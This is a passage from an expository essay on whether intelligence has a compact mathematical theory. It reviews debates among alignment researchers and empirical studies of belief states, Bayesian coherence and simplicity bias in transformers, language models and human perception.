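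Her better example is cryptography. People used codes for thousands of years with almost no theory. Claude Shannon developed the first mathematical theory in the 1940s, but it ignored limits on computation. Modern cryptographers assume that an attacker's computing power is limited, and they reduce the security of many different systems to a few conjectures about which problems are hard to solve. So a subject that looked like a collection of tricks acquired a fairly compact theory about reasoners with limited computing power. But cryptographers can choose codes that they know how to analyse and reject the rest. The example is therefore more encouraging for people who could build AI from parts they understand than for people trying to understand a brain or a trained network.

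### How much precision a theory needs

In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Shah compared theories of rationality with logic gates. He was proposing a test to replace the argument about which concepts are "real". A theory passes if it is precise enough for people to build layers of abstraction on it and use each layer without thinking about the ones below. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can assume that the answer will be the sum, but in C she has to remember that a large sum may not fit in the space reserved for it. If every layer had exceptions like this, nobody could keep track of them all.

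Shah suggested recognizing an imprecise theory by whether people can explain everything they do with it directly in the theory's own terms. For example, the theory of evolution implies that overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, and one sentence about resistant bacteria surviving explains why. Nobody could explain a search engine that way in terms of logic gates. Shah guessed that no theory of rationality would count as precise by this test, and Demski agreed that the test captured their disagreement.

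Small imperfections matter more as the number of layers grows. If failures are independent and each of six layers works as described 90% of the time, all six work together only 53% of the time. If each works 99.9% of the time, that figure rises to more than 99%.

Another participant objected that people have built valuable things on vague theories. Advice based on management theories makes companies in developing countries more productive, and political theories of liberty shaped the constitutions of several rich countries. Shah replied that these examples were all just one layer above the theory. He thought real AI systems would be at least two layers above the theories MIRI researchers were working on, because those theories would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce safe AI.

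Biology suggests that the test is less strict than it sounds. Ronald Fisher used natural selection to explain why most species have about as many males as females. If males were rarer, each would have more offspring on average, so parents who produced sons would have more grandchildren until the numbers evened out. In 1967, W. D. Hamilton added a layer to Fisher's argument. When n mothers lay their eggs in one place and the offspring mate there, brothers compete with each other for mates, so mothers do better with fewer sons. In the simplest version, the best proportion of sons is (n − 1)/2n, which is 25% for two mothers and 45% for ten. Several wasp species come fairly close to these numbers. Hamilton's formula makes a precise prediction two layers above the concept Ngo chose as his example of messiness.

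Shah had allowed that a theory can have a complicated input, such as fitness, if people can estimate it well in practice. Hamilton didn't need the details of a wasp's life because counting mothers was enough. A theory of rational agents needs the agent's beliefs and goals as inputs, and it is much less clear that anyone can estimate those for a brain or a large AI system. So a theory could pass the test for simple agents but fail it for complicated ones.

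Demski also questioned how much safety depends on prediction, since someone designing a secure computer system needs an argument with few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than an accurate model of every attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions must still be about the system people build, and that an imprecise theory several layers below that system would not justify much confidence in those assumptions.

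### Architecture and content

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI might overtake people, and much of the debate was about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky emphasized *architecture*, the general design by which a mind learns and reasons, while Hanson emphasized *content*, a huge stock of facts, skills and special methods that takes a long time to build up. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since 1984, but Yudkowsky thought it was a dead end.

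Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated only several million years ago, which left evolution little time to add many complicated new mechanisms, yet only people built cities. He took this to mean that a few changes in design can make an enormous difference. Hanson argued that people pulled ahead because they can pass on what they learn much better than chimpanzees can, so their knowledge accumulates. Both explanations fit the facts, and they overlap, since the ability to pass on knowledge may itself have come from a small change in design.

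Someone can believe that architecture matters most to intelligence without believing that intelligence has a simple theory, because a full description of the architecture could be very long. In an earlier paper, Yudkowsky argued that complicated biological machinery must be nearly universal in a species. If five parts of the eye each depended on a separate gene that only 20% of people had, only one person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. The differences between clever and less clever people are therefore slight compared with the machinery they share, and he thought that AI researchers should try to understand the vast complexity that separates people from amoebas.

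The human genome puts a rough upper limit on the length of the inherited part. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections, since even one bit per connection would take more than 10,000 times as much space. Most of the detail must come from growth and experience. But 750 megabytes is far more than a page of equations, so the limit is compatible with both View A and the intermediate view.

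Later AI systems provided some evidence for each side. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this in favour of architecture, since the program had used no human games. But a program can generate as many practice games as it needs from the rules of Go, and history and medicine can't be learned that way.

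Language models did learn a good deal of both, from very large collections of human writing. Their basic training rule is short and general, and nobody typed in the facts. This counts against Cyc and the idea that people must assemble a mind's content piece by piece, and it favours Yudkowsky's view of how a machine can acquire content. But it also supports Hanson's broader claim that powerful minds need a great deal of content, because a model with the same design and training rule learns very little from a small collection of text.

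The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, which he called the "bitter lesson" of AI research. This lesson is about how to build AI systems, and is weaker evidence about whether the finished systems reason in a simple way. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares accepts that general methods with more computing power are probably the fastest way to more powerful systems. But he denies that this shows there is nothing to learn about how those systems solve problems internally, and he thinks people have little hope of making very capable AI safe without a science of how it works.

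A short learning rule could find a simple method of reasoning that nobody built into it. Kosoy has argued that a simple mathematical theory of agency exists and that genes probably determine most of how human brains implement it. A commenter replied that the genes would not need to specify it. If the theory is simple, many different learning processes would probably arrive at something like it, because training rewards coherent action. The system would then have learned the simple structure along with grammar and street plans, and studying the training rule alone would not reveal it.

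## Whether trained networks and brains show this structure

If the claim about actual systems is true, some brains or networks should have the features that the ideal theories describe, such as beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, a preference for simple hypotheses, or consistent utilities. Finding these features is weaker evidence for the claim if the training task directly rewarded them, or if a large collection of separate methods would have produced the same result.

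### Belief states inside transformers

Most language models are *transformers*, neural networks that read a sequence of *tokens* (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and give a probability for each possible next token. As it reads, the network computes long lists of numbers called *activations*.

Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, R forever, where R is a fair coin flip, and someone who knows this starts reading at a random point. If she reads 0 and then 1, the next symbol must be the coin flip. If she reads 1 and then 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the pattern's 0 or its 1. Either way, the next symbol has a 50% chance of being 0. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. Her probabilities for where she is in the pattern are her *belief state*. To predict later symbols well, she has to distinguish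 these two belief states, even though they give the same prediction for the next symbol.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings from artificial sources to test whether transformers represent belief states. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct belief state for every input, then used linear regression to look for these belief states in the activations. For a source with three hidden states, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the regression recovered this fractal from the network's 64 final activations. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, so the regression had not created it.

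Another of their sources has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The distances between belief states in the network matched the distances between the correct ones with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was much weaker for distances between next-token predictions, with an R² of 0.31.

This was a success for the theory, which predicted an intricate shape before anyone had looked for it. But the task also trained the network to keep the belief state, because discarding it would make later predictions worse. Any network that did the task perfectly had to keep that information somewhere, though not necessarily in a form that linear regression can find. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the 36-state task perfectly without such a form. They also note that they had not shown that the network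 updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that their sources had at most five hidden states.

Agarwal (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, reports that small transformers matched exact Bayesian posteriors to within a thousandth of a bit on tasks they could not have memorized, while simpler networks of the same capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different tokens, modifies the ideal update. A belief state over ten hidden variables with three values each would have to cover 59,049 combinations. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), transformers can instead keep a separate belief state for each variable, which takes only 30 numbers here.

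All these networks learned from the artificial sources themselves. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six open language models 20,000-token strings of the letters F, Q and V from 40 artificial sources. They had designed 30 of the sources for the study, so the models had probably never seen them. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off, after which regression recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source. When Balcells and colleagues edited the activations for the last ten tokens to encode a different target belief state, the predictions shifted to fit the target. Inserting a random belief state did not shift the predictions towards that target.

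This is better evidence for the claim about actual systems, because nobody had trained the models on these sources. However, Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well. The models also typically predicted only about as accurately as a simple predictor that looks at about the last four tokens, which suggests that they held more information than they used.

Natural text is harder to study because nobody knows its true hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a known hidden state. While a language model wrote ordinary text, he pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token there was a 5% chance of switching to one of the two neighbouring directions. He then trained a small transformer on 400,000 of these documents. Its activations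 matched an ideal observer's beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could switch to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the match came from detecting the directions in the text, and only a little from learning how they follow one another.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for belief states in a language model reading natural text. It found one group of features that passed both a prediction test and an intervention test, and called its findings preliminary.

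### Networks trained on random programs

A network trained to predict sequences from many sources does best by averaging the sources' predictions, weighted by Bayes' rule, with each source's prior equal to its share of the training data. If the sources are random programs for a universal machine, this average is Solomonoff's predictor.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried a limited version of this. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained several kinds of network on the outputs of up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a loose benchmark based on the programs that generated the data. Transformers trained this way also did slightly better on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In a separate experiment, the largest transformer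 matched the exact Bayesian average over context trees, the hypotheses that Veness and colleagues used in their approximation of AIXI. But the transformers did poorly on sequences four times as long as the training sequences, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that any of the networks is universal.

The experiment used a task designed to teach networks this structure, so it shows that they can learn something like Solomonoff induction, but not that networks usually do. Language models learn from human writing instead. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that these models' ability to pick up new patterns from a prompt may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

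A network can be close to Solomonoff's ideal predictor on average and still fail badly in rare environments, because an approximation may lack the ideal's guarantees. Suppose a predictor copies Solomonoff's exactly, except after one opening string that has a probability of one in a million. After that string, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 1,000 bits. This adds at most 0.001 bits to its average total loss, so a test on typical data would hardly detect it. But in a world that always begins with that string, all 1,000 predictions are useless. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves that such an approximation's extra error can grow in proportion to 2ᴷ, where K is the complexity of the environment, while the ideal predictor's error bound grows only in proportion to K. It also proves that the extra error is small on average over environments drawn from the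 prior.

### Language models and the probability axioms

Researchers can also look for Bayesian beliefs by asking language models for probabilities and checking whether the answers are consistent with one another. The results depend a good deal on the model and on how they ask.

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a news source is careful, a 90% chance that its latest report is true if it is careful, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The axioms then require the model to give the report a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% chance of being true. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for such probabilities in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another. On 90 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed the required number by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which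 remained when Potash reworded the questions. Models that reasoned for longer were not more consistent.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, recent models calculated exact posteriors when the problem supplied the necessary probabilities, and they came close even without an exact formula by writing and running code. This ability is useful for science, but it is weak evidence about how the models form beliefs, just as a student's applying Bayes' rule with a textbook and a calculator wouldn't show that her brain is Bayesian.

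Language models also depart from probability theory in longer or less familiar tasks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that their roughly Bayesian updating gets worse over extended interactions. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), all the models departed from Bayes' rule even when instructed to follow it. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models in English, and three of them never rated "A and B" as more likely than A. But when a question varied the amount of some cause, all five models' estimates moved in the wrong direction in about 30% of cases. The rule about "A and B" is a standard example in psychology textbooks, so the models may have learned it as a separate fact.

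It isn't always clear which numbers count as a model's beliefs. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) checked whether the open model Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. The measured violation was 0.293 when the probabilities came from the model's first output token, and 0.122 when the model wrote them out as numbers. The model seems to have at least two sets of credences, although probability theory assumes that a reasoner has one.

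*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. People who believe the coherence arguments would expect this result, but so should people who think intelligence consists of many separate methods. Correct probabilities are always consistent with each other, so a system's answers will become more consistent as they become more accurate, whatever methods produce them. Developers can also train for consistency directly, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several successful attempts.

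### Simple functions before any training

A network could be biased toward simple functions before it sees any data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2023; journal version 2025) tests for this bias in networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and almost all of them are complicated. If every function were equally likely, a simple one would almost never come up. Mingard and colleagues set the networks' weights at random, and simple functions came up far more often than that. The bias was strong enough to offset the much larger number of complicated functions.

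They then treated these frequencies as a prior and used Bayes' rule to accurately predict which functions trained networks would learn. Larger initial weights weakened the bias, and the networks then did worse on new cases when the true function was simple.

The networks had this bias toward simplicity before training, so the training task can't have caused it. The bias also resembles Solomonoff's prior, although Mingard and colleagues had to measure simplicity with a compression method because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. It may have little to do with intelligence, since other researchers have found a similar bias in many systems that turn inputs into outputs, including RNA folding. Engineers also chose the standard range of initial weights partly because it worked, so some of the bias reflects their choice.

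*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a more direct connection. If training penalizes large weights by the right amount and finds the best possible network, the result comes as close as possible to the shortest description of the data as task complexity grows without limit. Real tasks are finite, and training isn't guaranteed to find the best network.

### Stated preferences and incoherent mistakes

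In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then looked for a single set of utilities that would explain the choices. They found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. Because the study fixed the descriptions of the outcomes in advance, the models' choices could have failed to fit any single set of utilities, unlike the behavior of the robot that only twitches.

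The coherence arguments predict this result, but other explanations are possible. Human writing consistently ranks some outcomes above others, such as saving ten lives above saving five, and a model that reproduces human judgements more accurately will also reproduce their consistency. Later training to make models helpful may add more rankings. Neither explanation requires the model to pursue the outcomes it ranks highly in its answers.

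The results also depend on how the questions are asked. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that survey-style measurements of language models' values were unstable when they changed the question format. Forced choices also can't reveal the preferential gaps that Thornley described, because someone who can't rank two options must still pick one. And if a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging its answers over both orders makes it look indifferent.

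*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes instead of preferences. It divides a model's error into *bias*, which is the same on every attempt, and *variance*, which changes between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance the model's *error-incoherence*.

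Hägele and colleagues found that this share rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting, on every task and frontier model they measured. Larger models' errors were more incoherent in some experiments and less incoherent in others. They conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate the problem.

This is compatible with the results of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can have consistent preferences and still make erratic mistakes. Error-incoherence is also a proportion, the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while variance falls. If training reduces the bias from 6 to 1 and the variance from 4 to 3, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, even though the model is better and steadier. The result therefore doesn't show that capable systems become less consistent overall, though it does count against the idea that they fail mainly by efficiently pursuing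 the wrong goal. Erratic failures fit easily with a view of intelligence as a collection of methods, but that view didn't predict how they would change with the length of the task.

### Agents that reach many goals

AIXI plans with an explicit model of its environment, while many trained agents map situations directly to actions. Richens and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that either kind of agent must contain a model of its environment if it is good enough at reaching many different goals.

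They assume that the environment has finitely many states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, that the agent can see the current state, and that it can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. The agent must handle goals with many steps, and its chance of reaching each goal must be at least some fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

The proof recovers the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door 30% of the time, but we don't know this. We give the agent a goal it can meet either by pressing a red button and then having the lever open the door at most k times in 100 tries, or by pressing a blue button and then having it open the door more than k times. A perfect agent presses blue when k is small and red when k is large. It switches when k is about 30, so we can estimate the probability from where it switches. An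 agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one can choose wrongly only when the less likely result has a probability of at least 1/3, which limits the error in our estimate to about three percentage points. Longer goals give more precise estimates, but an agent that only handles single-step goals need not contain a model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with partial observability and randomness, which are closer to those real agents face.

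In this theorem, an agent "contains" a world model only in the weak sense that someone could work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's policy. An enormous lookup table of good actions would qualify, even though it has no separate model and does no planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many different things, and that even a policy can count as having one implicitly. The theorem also applies to a large collection of special methods if they work well enough together, so we can't use it to determine which kind of system an agent is.

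Looking inside networks gives more specific evidence. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves and recovered the state of the board from its activations. As Shai and colleagues point out, the board determines which moves can follow, so their theory would predict this. Anyone who thinks networks learn what a task requires would also predict it, because a network can't reliably list the legal moves without some record of the board.

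### Sight, touch and quick guesses

Some of the best evidence for Bayesian brains comes from perception. In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight, touch or both. Suppose someone's estimates are typically off by 3 millimetres when she looks and 6 when she touches. If she has no other information, then by Bayes' rule she should weight each estimate by the inverse of its squared error, which gives 80% to sight and 20% to touch. If the ridge looks 55 millimetres high and feels 60, she should judge it to be 56. Using both senses should also reduce her typical error to about 2.7 millimetres.

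Ernst and Banks measured each sense separately and used the results to predict the judgements people would make with both. As they blurred the visual image more, people relied more on touch, by nearly the predicted amount. The framework predicted these judgements better than the older idea that sight simply dominates touch.

However, people seem to learn this skill through practice. Monica Gori and colleagues found in 2008 that children under about eight let one sense dominate. People who combine sight and touch almost perfectly also make large errors in other kinds of reasoning. *BASIL* (2025) lists several of these errors documented by psychologists and economists, including neglecting prior probabilities and changing beliefs too little in response to new evidence. A specialized mechanism for combining the senses would explain this contrast better than a general Bayesian method.

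The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people often do well by ignoring information. One of his examples is a rule called *take-the-best*. To guess which of two German cities is larger, someone using it checks clues one at a time, from most to least reliable, starting with one such as whether either city is the national capital. She stops at the first clue that favours one city and picks that city. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with other methods on 20 real data sets, on subjects such as city populations and house prices.

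| Method | Average number of clues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Count the clues in favour of each option | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but did worst on new ones, because it estimated many weights from few examples and picked up accidental patterns. So a quick rule can beat a more thorough method even when computation is unlimited. This fits the view that intelligence consists of many methods, each suited to certain problems. But the rule's success doesn't show that people use it, and ordinary regression is not the Bayesian ideal because it doesn't start from a sensible prior.

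In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that the decision rules take-the-best and clue counting are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors, while ordinary regression corresponds to having almost no prior. In their simulations, the most accurate methods had priors of intermediate strength, which reduced the weight of some information without ignoring it. This supports using the Bayesian framework to judge rules, but it doesn't show which rules people follow.

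The dispute is now more about how people actually reason than about whether they match the ideal. Potash cites work by Zhu and colleagues that attributes people's inconsistent probabilities to *sampling*, in which the mind estimates a probability by imagining or recalling a few cases. Suppose A has a probability of 50% and "A and B" has a probability of 40%. Someone who imagines five separate cases for each will rate "A and B" as more likely about a quarter of the time. In some famous experiments, though, most people made this mistake. To explain that, the theory also assumes that people start from a prior and may imagine fewer cases for the more complicated statement. Because the prior and the number of cases are adjustable, the theory can fit many patterns of error, so a good fit is weaker evidence than the result of Ernst and Banks, who fixed every number in their prediction before they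 tested it.
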